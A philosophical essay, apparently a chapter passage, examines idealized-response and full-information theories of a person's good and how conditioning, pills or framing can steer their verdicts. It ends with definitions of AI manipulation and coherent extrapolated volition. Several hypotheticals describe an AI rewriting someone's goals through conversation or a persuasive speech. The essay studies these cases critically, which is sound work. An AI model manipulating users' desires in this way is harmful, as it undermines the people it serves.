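5. Ideal agents must therefore live among other ideal agents, and all of them must want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

The ideally coherent Caligula, whom Sharon Street discusses in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), is a well-known counterexample to convergence. He wants above all to torture people for fun, makes no mistake about the facts, and has no other value that conflicts with this one. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values, so she accepts that Caligula has reason to torture. She softens this by pointing out how unlike any real person he would be, and the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

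Michael Smith's argument implies that Caligula is not an ideal agent, however coherent he may be. Caligula's desires threaten the capacities of the people around him, so those people are not ideal agents either, and his own capacities depend on theirs. The weak point is step 5. A tyrant might be safe among people who were far from ideal but reliably harmless to him, for instance because he had trained them from birth to obey. Smith calls the shared desires the most straightforward explanation of robustness, but he does not show that no other explanation is possible. The argument still gives a reason for the desires to help and not to interfere, whereas simply defining an ideal observer as benevolent gives none.

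Even if the argument for convergence succeeds, the convergence is limited, because agents also have a reason to satisfy whatever other desires they happen to have. An influencer who deceives the music student acts against the reason not to interfere, but once the student wants to watch the screen for its own sake, she has a reason to watch it.

The shared reasons are also vague. Michael Smith imagines a continuous scale of pains, from agony that makes action impossible to a twinge that affects nothing, and says there is no exact point at which causing pain becomes interference. Influence presumably varies in the same way, from a lie that disables a person's judgement to a slightly loaded choice of words.

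He suggests narrowing the vagueness by reflective equilibrium, using only moral judgements that reflect some sense of Enlightenment values such as freedom, equality and respect. This restriction excludes Caligula's judgements. Where reflection leaves the vagueness unresolved, people can settle on personal commitments or social rules. Actual people therefore fill in the details, and an influencer could sway which rules they adopt, within the limits set by the shared reasons.

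### Immunity and its price

A verdict expresses what people care about only if it would have been different had they cared about different things. Someone can change the verdict by changing what people care about only if it depends on them in this same way. So the less an account's verdicts depend on actual people, the less anyone can alter those verdicts by influencing people, and the weaker the account's claim to express what people care about.

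Firth's ideal observer is immune to manipulation because he is so remote from actual people. Firth wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God", and Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear how we could know such a being's reactions or why they should bind or motivate us. If the observer disapproved of music, the student might reasonably ask what that had to do with her. On Street's account, Caligula's reasons come from his own values, so he could not raise this objection. But an influencer who turned a decent man into a coherent Caligula would then give him reasons to torture. Real people have many conflicting values, so the influencer would have to change a great many of them.

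Full convergence would avoid the trade-off. Everyone would reach the same verdict from her own starting point, so each could regard it as her own, and changing the starting points would not alter it. Without full convergence, a theorist can still choose which parts of human psychology to rely on. A capacity for sympathy is probably harder to change than an opinion about a tax or a taste for the screen, so an account built on it would be harder to manipulate, although changing people's sympathy would still change the verdict.

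## Ideal advisors with full information

A theory of one person's good does not need convergence, because what is good for her may differ from what is good for anyone else. Full information theories start from her own desires and correct her ignorance. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives some of the cases that make this approach attractive. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. He stops wanting to see someone hanged when he learns that the person is the defence attorney and not the accused. The later desires seem better than the earlier ones, apparently because he is better informed.

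### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire". He counts a desire as rational if a person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy", a course of reflection in which nobody tells the person what is worth wanting. As Velleman describes the procedure in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the person draws on the accepted science of his day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. He then repeatedly and vividly represents to himself every piece of this information that would have a specific effect on his desires.

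This procedure might undo some conditioning. Suppose the music student dislikes practising because someone paired it with small annoyances. If she often pictures an hour of practice without the annoyances, and reminds herself who arranged them, the association may weaken and the dislike disappear. But this prediction about her psychology could be wrong. If the dislike survives, it passes Brandt's test, whatever caused it.

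Brandt's restriction to the science of the day also lets an influencer change what it is rational for someone to want. A company could do this by keeping a finding out of science altogether, whereas hiding a fact from someone normally makes her mistaken about her good without changing it. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of these debates that the writer gwern posted on the forum LessWrong, reports Loeb's objection that the restriction makes a person's good implausibly relative.

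How she pictures the facts also matters. A trumpeter who repeatedly pictured the saliva collecting in her instrument might lose her taste for playing, even though she had always known about it. If she pictured a concert hall instead, her taste might grow. Both images are vivid and accurate, so Brandt's instructions don't favour either. He could require her to use every accurate image, but she would still have to take them in some order and dwell on each for some time. Someone who controlled the images could probably influence which of her desires survived.

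### Why Railton uses an advisor

Full information changes a person, including what she has reason to do. A student who does not understand harmony has good reason to take lessons, but her fully informed self already understands harmony and has no use for them. If the student's good were whatever her informed self would want for itself, it would not include the lessons, even though her ignorance makes them useful to her.

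*The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope 1978) named this kind of mistake. Roughly, someone commits the conditional fallacy by defining a fact in terms of what would happen if some condition held, when bringing about the condition would change the fact. Shope found the fallacy in the work of six epistemologists, Roderick Firth among them, and also in John Rawls's definition of "good" and some versions of the ideal observer theory. Lewis's sorcerer creates a similar problem, because striking the glass would lead him to remove the fragility that the blow was supposed to test.

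In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a definition that avoids the problem by asking the informed person for advice. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the steps:

1. Take an actual person, A.
2. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about his constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, including the relevant laws of nature. He is now A+, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means.
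3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

A's good is what A+ would want for A. The student's advisor knows that she does not understand harmony, so he can want her to take lessons that he does not need. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* explains that Sobel uses an advisor for the same purpose in his account of reasons for action. Some of a person's reasons exist only because she is not ideal, and an account based only on what her ideal self had reason to do would omit them.

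The advisor needs a way to move from his own desires to suitable desires for A. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an advisor who has developed a fine palate and wants expensive wine for himself. He does not want A to want it, because A would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. Shemmer points out that this reasoning relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being that the definition was supposed to explain. An advisor might also want leisure for himself and hard work for A, and we would hardly conclude that hard work was good for A.

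Railton's definition therefore seems to rely on the advisor's goodwill towards A. Shemmer argues that requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, much as the same requirement threatened to do for the ideal observer account. Without that requirement, the advisor's goodwill depends on what A was originally like and how idealization changed him. If an influencer taught a woman to despise herself, her informed self might despise her too.

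### A changed person gets a changed advisor

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes Railton as holding that a person's good consists of natural facts that are independent of opinion. The student can therefore be wrong about her own good, and convincing her that the screen is good for her does not make it so. But the relevant facts include her desires and temperament, which an influencer can change. Since A+ is an improved version of A, changing A usually changes A+.

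Planting a false belief in her, such as that practising damages her hearing, does not change what is good for her, because her advisor knows the belief is false. But conditioning her to have a basic desire for the screen can change what is good for her, because her advisor starts out with the same desire and Railton's definition does not require him to discount desires because of how they arose.

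The conditioning can affect the ideal advisor's advice even if full information restores his own love of music, because he is still advising a student who rates an hour of practice at 1 and an hour at the screen at 10. Suppose she has 300 free hours, and 100 hours of practice would bring back her original ratings of 6 for practice and 2 for the screen.

| Ratings the advisor adds up | 300 hours of music | 300 hours at the screen |
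|---|---|---|
| Those she would have during each hour | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| Her original ones | 1,800 | 600 |

If the advisor wants the student to enjoy her time as she spends it, he will recommend the screen. He will recommend music only if he sticks to her original ratings. Railton has the advisor consider A's actual condition to avoid the conditional fallacy, and this also makes the student's conditioning relevant to the advice.

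### One mind and many lives

An advisor who compares lives has to know what each would be like. Shemmer notes that a person choosing between two films needs to know how each would affect her, which she could learn only by seeing them. Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that no single mind could have this kind of knowledge of all its possible lives.

Suppose the advisor experiences the lives one after another. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his earlier example of first kisses. Someone who has had many first kisses can't experience another as she would if she had never kissed anyone. The advisor's earlier lives likewise change how she experiences the later ones, so her knowledge of the later ones is inaccurate.

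Amnesia between the lives would let the advisor begin each one fresh, but she would judge each life without remembering the others, and her judgements at different times might conflict. Restoring all her memories at the end would allow her to compare the lives, but she would by then be unlike anyone who had lived only one. Sobel also held, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations full information removes play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value things. For example, a first kiss presumably matters partly because a person gets only one.

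If the advisor experiences the lives one after another, their order can affect the verdict. Ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and anyone who could choose the order might well find one that gave the verdict he wanted. Amnesia between lives prevents this only if it removes every effect of the earlier lives. Real amnesia often spares habits and skills, and a restlessness acquired in one life might similarly carry over into the next.

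Sobel describes how people who test ice cream might deal with a small version of this problem by cleansing the taster's palate, making sure she is equally hungry for each flavour and varying the order. In a thought experiment, we could go further and start a fresh copy of the student for every possible order. Nobody could then gain anything by choosing an order, but the copies might disagree, and we would need a rule for combining their verdicts.

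A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that two lives are incomparable when some informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other. If we included a version for every order in which the person could be informed, nobody could steer the verdict by choosing the order, because a verdict would count only if all the versions agreed. This rule would also leave many important choices without an answer.

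Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the advisor must never make a mistake. *Against utilitarianism* also describes a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell defends a rough ranking of lives made by comparing them in pairs, arguing that ordinary judgements are rough too. This answer is reasonable if the errors are small and random, but less reassuring if someone can choose the order of the comparisons and so push the errors in whichever direction suits them.

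Anton Tupa, in a dissertation of the same year, denied that the advisor needs to live the lives. He thought she could judge a life correctly from facts about it, without taking up its point of view. This would remove the problem of the order of experiences, but someone might still influence her by how they presented the facts.

Sobel counts Velleman and Loeb among the critics who doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of all her options. Loeb also pointed out that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that judgements about a person's good may keep changing as new information comes in. If the student favours music after a hundred facts and the screen after a hundred and one, whoever chooses when to stop adding facts can determine the verdict. Nobody could do this if the information were truly full, but any attempt to estimate the fully informed verdict has to stop earlier, and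 that stopping point can be exploited. Gwern thinks that such practical limits do not affect a sufficiently powerful reasoner, and he rejects Loeb's appeal to the laws of human psychology because the laws of physics would allow other kinds of mind.

### Whether the advice has authority

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as secular or religious, or in the arts or in business. Each choice would make us a different person with different loves and hates. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be such a psychological chameleon that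 she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

Rosati's other argument grants that the advisor is possible but questions why anyone should listen to her. Norlin describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but the person herself may lack empathy and so be unmoved by what the advisor wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would like her to.

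Shemmer reports Rosati's further worry that becoming fully informed changes a personality so much that it might introduce repugnant traits. Such changes could also be used to steer the advice, because two advisors who end up with the same information might respond differently depending on the order in which they acquired it. An advisor who first lived through the experiences of torturers might become too callous to respond properly to those of their victims, while one who began with the victims might keep her sympathy throughout.

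In Shemmer's example, a man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but do not require. The informed self wants the actual self to follow him, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so just because he is told of this wish. Shemmer suggests that advice should count only if someone the actual self reasonably trusts could, in principle, see the justification for it.

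This condition would exclude a conversion that resulted only from the order of the man's experiences, since the order gives him no reason to convert. But what counts as a good justification may depend partly on the actual person's other beliefs and values, and an influencer could change those. Shemmer concludes that even the best version of Railton's account conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

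A more modest idealization would keep the advisor closer to the actual person. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept one, since she herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The student would probably recognize such an advisor as herself. But as with Brandt's test, someone who controls which information is available can change the verdict.

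Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against Rosati's objection that they cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Rosati argues that a person's ideals may conflict with her present motivations. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are part of her motivations. A student who craves screen time but still hopes to be a serious musician would therefore keep that hope when idealized. Someone who wanted to make the student's ideal advisor favour screen time might have to change her hope as well as her craving.

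### Why a subjectivist would idealize

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should idealize those desires. He compares idealizing desires to keeping a watch's battery charged, which we do because the watch is supposed to track the time, and the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no such reason to charge the battery. Similarly, idealizing desires makes sense if they track a value that is independent of them, but a subjectivist denies that they do.

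Enoch argues that subjectivists have a natural reason to count a person's actual desires, because they want her good to suit her as she is. He thinks they turn to idealized desires because these give more plausible answers, and he considers this move ad hoc. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise our concept of value is in a better position.

Sobel replies that idealization tracks the facts about what an option would be like. If a person desires an option because she has a false picture of it, she in a sense desires the option as she imagines it, and correcting the picture shows whether she wants the real one. This does not presuppose that the option has any value of its own, and it need not alienate her from her good. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it has no reason to find that fact alien. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing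 Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply answers the charge that a subjectivist has no reason to idealize. It also explains why idealization should undo the student's false belief about her hearing, which gives her a false picture of practising. But it gives no reason to undo her conditioning if she now pictures the screen accurately, including how much she would enjoy it, so a subjectivist who wants to discount the conditioned desire needs another reason.

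### Letting the actual person choose an advisor

Horne argued in 2022 that idealization usually leaves a person with many ideal selves who disagree. His example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships, but most of all wants to protect the environment. One ideal version of her might recommend becoming a marine biologist, and another a green-tech banker. A third, though perfectly informed and coherent, might be a violent eco-terrorist. Choosing the version closest to the actual Greenie does not obviously help, because several may be equally close. Horne also sees no reason why being closer should give a version more authority.

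He considers letting the ideal selves vote. On his view, a person has as many ideal selves as there are consistent starting sets of her desires and values, including sets with only one member. Three compatible desires give seven such sets. If an influencer plants a fourth desire compatible with the rest, there are fifteen sets, and eight of them include the planted desire. More than half of the voters then start with a desire the influencer supplied, though they need not all vote for what the influencer wants.

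Horne thinks that some voting rule could settle most disagreements among a person's ideal selves, but he rejects voting because hardly anyone could work out the result, and a person who did might reasonably feel no motivation to follow it. He prefers to let the actual person choose. If she were aware of all her ideal selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that self would want her to do. He compares the chosen self to a trustee, who uses her own judgement about the interests of the person she represents.

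The actual self is badly informed and sometimes irrational, which was the reason for idealizing her. Horne answers that idealization has already removed those faults from every candidate, so she can't choose an irrational one. He thinks giving her the final say also makes the advice less alien to her.

This account does make the ideal depend again on influences on the actual self, since conditioning can affect both which ideal selves she has and which of them she would choose. Commitments can matter too, because Horne holds that her later ideal selves take account of those she has already made. Someone who got the student to sign a five-year contract to review television could change which ideal selves she had to choose from next year.

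On Horne's proposal, even a planted belief may again affect the result. Railton's advisor would correct the student's belief that practising damages her hearing, whereas Horne's student, who chooses between the ideal selves, is still fallible and less than fully informed. She would know what the musician among them recommends and how it fits into a plan for her life, but if she still believed the plan would make her deaf, she might well choose a different ideal self.

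Someone who can influence only Greenie's choice of advisor cannot give her an advisor who is not one of her ideal selves. This does not protect her much, because one of those selves is an eco-terrorist. Horne imagines her looking over the candidates and realizing that the eco-terrorist is what she has been looking for all along. A skilled recruiter could prepare her to react that way.

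## Pills and upbringings that change desires

A subjectivist could discount a conditioned desire that survives full information by saying that it arose in the wrong way. The appeal of such a rule is easiest to see when the change of desires is the only thing wrong.

### What different standards say about the pill

In a case Richard Arneson described in 2006, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace all his desires with a few that are easy to satisfy, such as desires for mindless work and television. Taking it would leave him more satisfied over his lifetime.

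In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules changes the new desires to a happy obsession with science. Arneson would leave Sam, his friends and his career, and live modestly so he could spend his time reading. This makes the case harder to dismiss, because few people look down on reading science. St. Jules adds that Arneson would have a happy and fulfilling life without the pill, and would have no false beliefs after taking it.

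Suppose Arneson has had 20 adult years with a satisfaction of 7 out of 10 and has 30 years left. He will stay at 7 without the pill and rise to 9 with it. Judged by his present desires, a year of the reading life scores only 1.

| Desires that count | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Present desires, applied to the next 30 years | 210 | 30 |
| Desires he will have during those years | 210 | 270 |
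| Desires he has at each time in his adult life | 350 | 410 |
| Only desires that exist whether or not he takes the pill | 210 | 30 |

He should refuse if only his present desires count. But that standard also allows a young man to ignore everything he will want in old age, and St. Jules agrees that people can be unfair to their future selves in this way.

If later desires count, Arneson should take the pill, and it would be better for him if someone forced it on him. Adding up satisfaction over his whole life gives the same answer. We could subtract something for the frustration of his original desires, but taking the pill is still better for him unless we subtract at least 60, and St. Jules stipulates that the gain is larger than the loss. John Rawls objected in 1982 that views like this treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment for a life with more satisfaction.

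A 1984 example from Derek Parfit shows a problem with judging a life by adding up its satisfied desires. Someone addicts you to a drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. You wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, which you satisfy at once. Thirty years of this produce nearly 11,000 strong, satisfied desires, but hardly anyone would think the addiction had improved their life. Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's life as a whole. This solves the problem for the drug, because the addict would still prefer a life without it, but not for Arneson's pill, which also changes a person's preferences about their whole life.

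St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson if he prefers not to take it. Arneson will have the new desires only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses, he neglects nobody's wishes. One might object that ignoring these desires makes him like the young man who ignores his old age, but the young man will grow old whatever he does.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls people reactive desire satisfactionists if they think that we benefit someone by satisfying the desires she already has. Proactive desire satisfactionists think that acquiring new satisfied desires also benefits her directly.

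The reactive view gives an attractive answer about the pill but a strange one about upbringing. Suppose parents are choosing between a musical and an athletic childhood for their two-year-old daughter. Most of what she will care about as an adult depends on their choice, so a view that counts only the desires she will have either way implies that they should ignore nearly all of it. If they instead counted new frustrated desires as bad without counting new satisfied ones as good, the safest upbringing would be the one that left her wanting as little as possible.

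A compromise would let new desires outweigh old ones only when the gain passes some threshold. St. Jules rejects this because a large enough gain would still override what Arneson cares about now. He also considers the view that we cannot compare satisfaction before and after the pill. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason to prevent the accident.

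Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, asks whether preferences can guide a choice that will change them. His example is someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. If she follows the preference she will have after choosing, either choice will turn out to be wrong. Suppose that if married, she would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 7, and that if single, she would rate single life at 5 and marriage at 8. Bykvist concludes that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant, which rules out the 7 and the 8. If we compare the remaining ratings, 4 for marriage and 5 for single life, she should stay single.

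So unstable preferences can set a standard, but that standard doesn't protect Arneson. If he takes the pill, the ratings he would have given the reading life over 30 years without it don't count, because they belong to a life he would not be leading. His dread just before he swallows the pill may count, because it belongs to the life in which he takes it. But if we add up his feelings over time, a few days of dread weigh very little against 30 contented years.

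### Desires that shrink to fit

Even without a pill, a person's desires can change so that they are easier to satisfy. In the fable that gave Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available through a process the person does not notice. He distinguishes this from deliberately planning one's character, as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can have.

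Dale Dorsey gives an example of deliberate change. Faith, an admired Air Force pilot, has long wanted to become an astronaut, but she could take a pill that would make her want to be an admired Air Force pilot instead. If she takes it, she deliberately fits her desires to her situation, which the fox does without noticing.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in an Andhra Pradesh village without a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation. If their good consisted in satisfying the desires they had then, they would have been doing fairly well, and the programme would have harmed them by making them want more. Nussbaum judges their situation by a list of central capabilities, such as being able to have good health, which she thinks people are entitled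 to whether or not they have learned to want them. Poverty can't lower this standard by lowering what people want, but for the capabilities on the list, the standard gives up the idea that people's responses determine what is good.

A response-dependent theorist could try to discount the women's contentment because of its origin, but she can't discount every desire that has adapted to what is possible. Nussbaum herself points out that a child who wants to fly like a bird eventually stops wanting to, and is probably better off for it.

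Rosati, in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), explains why everyone fits some of their desires to their circumstances. A person, as a being with a capacity for autonomy, always has more preferences than she can satisfy. Her money and materials are limited, but the more important limit is that she has only one, finite life. She also ages, so a pursuit open to her at twenty may be closed at fifty. Every person therefore has to work out how to live with many preferences and limited resources.

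Suppose that the music student also wants to be a surgeon and a gymnast. She has time to train for only one of these careers, and if she chooses music or surgery, she will be too old for gymnastics by the time she finishes. If she gives up gymnastics and gradually stops missing it, her desires have shrunk to fit her circumstances, but nothing has gone wrong. In the village, the problem seems to be that poverty had largely shaped the women's desires before they had much chance to consider what they wanted. This suggests that a rule about origins should consider whether the person was able to take part in forming the desire, not only whether some limit helped to cause it.

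### Discounting desires by their origin

A rule of this kind is a history condition. In its simplest form, it says:

> A desire counts towards a person's good only if it did not arise through a process of kind K.

Such a rule would let a subjectivist ignore the student's conditioned love of the screen, even though she is fully informed and has no doubts about it. But K is hard to define. It can't include every process that begins outside the person, because every desire has outside causes. A woman who loves music because her parents sang to her and paid for lessons did not choose her parents. Even her ability to examine her desires came partly from her upbringing, so we can't find an uncaused self underneath and ask what it wants.

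The method of influence doesn't clearly distinguish the parents from the conditioner either. He paired the screen with small rewards, but parents also reward practice with praise, and teachers turn dull exercises into games.

A history condition also makes a person's good depend on more than what she is like now. Suppose that two women have exactly the same desires, beliefs and temperament, but one acquired her love of film from a good teacher and the other from conditioning. Under the condition, an hour of watching films would be good for the first and worthless for the second. This conflicts with the usual reason for basing a person's good on her desires, which is that her good should suit her as she is, because the two women are now alike.

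A history condition is also hard to apply after someone's desires have changed. Suppose that someone has already forced the pill on Arneson. If his new desires count for nothing and his old ones are gone, nothing is good for him any more. If his old desires still count, his friends should perhaps take away his books and send him back to Sam, whom he no longer loves. Neither conclusion seems right. A history condition is more plausible as a rule for deciding whether to change someone than as a rule for how to treat them afterward. Under such a rule, the influencer would get no credit for the new desires, but other people would not have to ignore them.

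### Telling education from manipulation by its method

If K is manipulation, the rule needs a definition of manipulation that excludes education. One approach is to distinguish the two by method. The conditioner works by association, while the good teacher gives reasons, so perhaps desires that result from conversation and argument should count.

*New circumstances, new values?* gives a case in which this fails. Hardly anybody objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them, but most people object to brainwashing. No human can rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes, but an AI might be able to, in which case the conversation would also be brainwashing. The post warns that our approval of such conversations may depend on what we expect them to lead to. A rule that approves of conversation as a method relies on conversation being fairly weak, as it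 has been so far.

More detailed definitions of manipulation consider how the influence works as well as its outward form. Tarsney compares several in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an AI manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Tarsney objects that manipulation need not be covert, since people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them.

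Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an AI manipulates a person when it provokes a response that benefits the AI and has one of three causes: the AI bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the AI pressured the person by threatening a penalty. Tarsney thinks that bypassing deliberation is the wrong thing to look for, since we also bypass it when we simply believe a trustworthy adviser. He says he follows navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past a particular billboard. He deliberates just as little when the app takes him home by the best road.

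On Tarsney's own definition, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen the relevant information and had time to think. He bases the standard on what she would endorse rather than on what is really good for her because the latter would permit paternalism. A system that exaggerated the short-term health benefits of exercise might improve someone's health, but on this definition it manipulates her if she would still choose not to exercise after seeing the evidence.

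The definition is meant for regulating what AI systems write, and it works better for that than as a history condition. It applies only to statements, so it doesn't cover pills. It also permits some methods that most people would call manipulative. For example, it would allow a hypnotic phrase that got the student to practise, provided she would have endorsed practising anyway. A theorist who cares about how desires arise will probably want to reject such a phrase.

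### Consent before and approval after

Consent is a second way to draw the line. It seems to separate Arneson, who doesn't want the pill, from Faith, if she decides to take hers. It also makes sense of what Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which someone works towards a value that she cannot yet fully appreciate. A man who signs up for a poetry class because he hopes to love poetry has in a way agreed to the change in his desires, without yet knowing what he will be getting.

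Young children cannot consent to their upbringing, so a strict rule against counting desires formed without consent would discount much of what every adult wants. It is also not always clear what an adult has agreed to. Someone who accepts a ten-minute conversation with an AI has not agreed to have her goals changed. Even if she knows what will happen, an earlier influence might have made her willing. The conditioner could start by making the student want to be conditioned, and her consent to the rest would then be sincere. Requiring that her consent be free of manipulation would be circular, because the appeal to consent was supposed to define manipulation.

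Consent may also bear on what an influencer is permitted to do rather than on what is good for the person. A rule against changing people without their consent doesn't by itself make the change bad for them. St. Jules makes this point against anyone who thinks that the pill would be better for Arneson but that we must not force it on him. If the rule covers only our own conduct, it doesn't even give us a reason to stop someone else from forcing the pill on him.

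Later endorsement handles upbringing better. Many adults are glad that their parents taught them to read, and some are glad that they had piano lessons. Later endorsement also allows for improvements that the earlier person would have resisted. A slaveholder might dread becoming an abolitionist and refuse to listen to anyone who could make him one, yet be grateful afterwards that somebody changed his mind.

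But the process that changes the desires can also produce the gratitude. Consider three versions of Arneson's pill:

- The first makes him love science and leave Sam, but he misses her and wishes he had refused.
- The second also removes his memories of having been happy with Sam, so that he has no opinion about the change.
- The third leaves his memories intact but makes him delighted that he took it.

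The first pill fails a test of whether Arneson later endorses the change in his desires. The third passes, but it also changes how he judges that change. Anyone who knows about the test and wants to change his desires will design the pill to make him grateful too. Telling Arneson exactly how the pill works won't prevent this, because he can know that it caused his gratitude and still be grateful.

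We might ask for approval from some part of the person that the pill did not affect, but there is no such part if the pill has replaced everything he cares about. Education can come close to doing the same, since a good teacher changes the standards by which her pupil later judges her teaching. Requiring both earlier consent and later endorsement would rule out the forced pill, but it would also discount the former slaveholder's new concern for the people he had enslaved.

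### A possible circle

Many idealizations require that nobody has manipulated the person. If we also define manipulation by an idealization, we may end up with a circle:

1. An influence is manipulative if it moves a person away from what she would choose under ideal conditions.
2. Conditions are ideal only if nobody has manipulated her.

Suppose an AI gives the music student a speech that makes her want the screen for its own sake. With all the facts and plenty of time, she would choose the screen if she had heard the speech and music if she had not. To apply the definition, we have to know whether ideal conditions include having heard the speech.

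If we assume that the speech is manipulative, we leave it out of the ideal conditions. She would then choose music under those conditions, so the speech moved her away from her ideal choice and counts as manipulative. If we assume that it isn't manipulative, we leave it in. She would then choose the screen, so the speech moved her towards her ideal choice and doesn't count as manipulative. Both answers are consistent, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. The circle is vicious here because the answer depends entirely on what we assumed.

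The circle does no harm if the other conditions settle her choice. Suppose the speech falsely says that practising damages her hearing, and has no other effect. Once she has the facts, she chooses music whether or not she heard the speech. Either way, the speech moved her away from that choice, so it is manipulative. The circle therefore causes trouble only when an influence changes what she would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. Those are also the cases where an idealization needed a separate ban on manipulation.

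Tarsney avoids the circle because his semi-ideal conditions don't mention manipulation. Under these conditions, a person has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. He does not assume that she believes the right things or reasons well. He wants conditions we could approximate with real people, so that we can find out what they choose without first agreeing on what is rational or good. He admits that testing even one AI model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

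A theorist could use these semi-ideal conditions to define manipulation, and then use that definition in a more demanding idealization that defines value. This would not be circular, because each definition relies only on earlier ones. Describing the influence in independent terms, such as "conditioning by paired rewards", would also avoid circularity, although the description might cover too many or too few cases.

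Even if the account isn't circular, it has to specify whose semi-ideal choice counts. The AI's speech passes if we use the student's choice after hearing it, because the speech changed what she would choose, but it fails if we use the choice of her earlier self. The good teacher of film may still pass if we use the earlier self, because the student might have come to love the same films without the teacher if she had seen them and had time to think about them. Information and time would not have had the same effect as the conditioner's rewards.

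This is probably the most promising way to separate the teacher from the conditioner, but it depends on what the available information contains. If the AI publishes its speech, the speech becomes part of the public record, and the earlier student would have to read it under semi-ideal conditions. We could leave out everything that AI systems have written, or everything published after a certain date, without mentioning manipulation. Leaving out only the manipulative speeches would make the account circular again.

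## Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an idealization that starts from everybody alive as the first goal of an AI far more capable than its makers. Anyone designing such an idealization has to decide whose wishes count, and from what date, for billions of people at once. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as unfinished. He changed his mind about part of it within two days, left both versions in the text, and said that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005.

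### Fred and the boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A, when it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in one sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. To work it out, an AI would take a model of Fred's mind, add what the AI knew about the boxes, and apply an extrapolation procedure. Calling a procedure extrapolation doesn't guarantee that it finds Fred's volition, since someone could use the name for imagining Fred replaced by a potted plant and reading his wishes from the waving of its leaves.

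In the full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition is what humankind would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. If Fred knew more, he would choose box B. Thinking faster includes thinking better, so a person who had planned an elaborate way to reach a banana would find the simple one.

To explain the wish to be a better person, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and its history and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his volition. The same reasoning gives the conditioned music student some protection.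 If she wishes she did not crave the screen, the extrapolation can remove the craving. If the conditioning has also made her glad of the craving, more thought might still change her mind, but the proposal does not ensure that it would.

People change one another's minds, so Yudkowsky's proposal requires the AI to model how people would influence each other as they matured, rather than extrapolate each person as if she made her decisions alone. The AI might leave out some of those influences, and his example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

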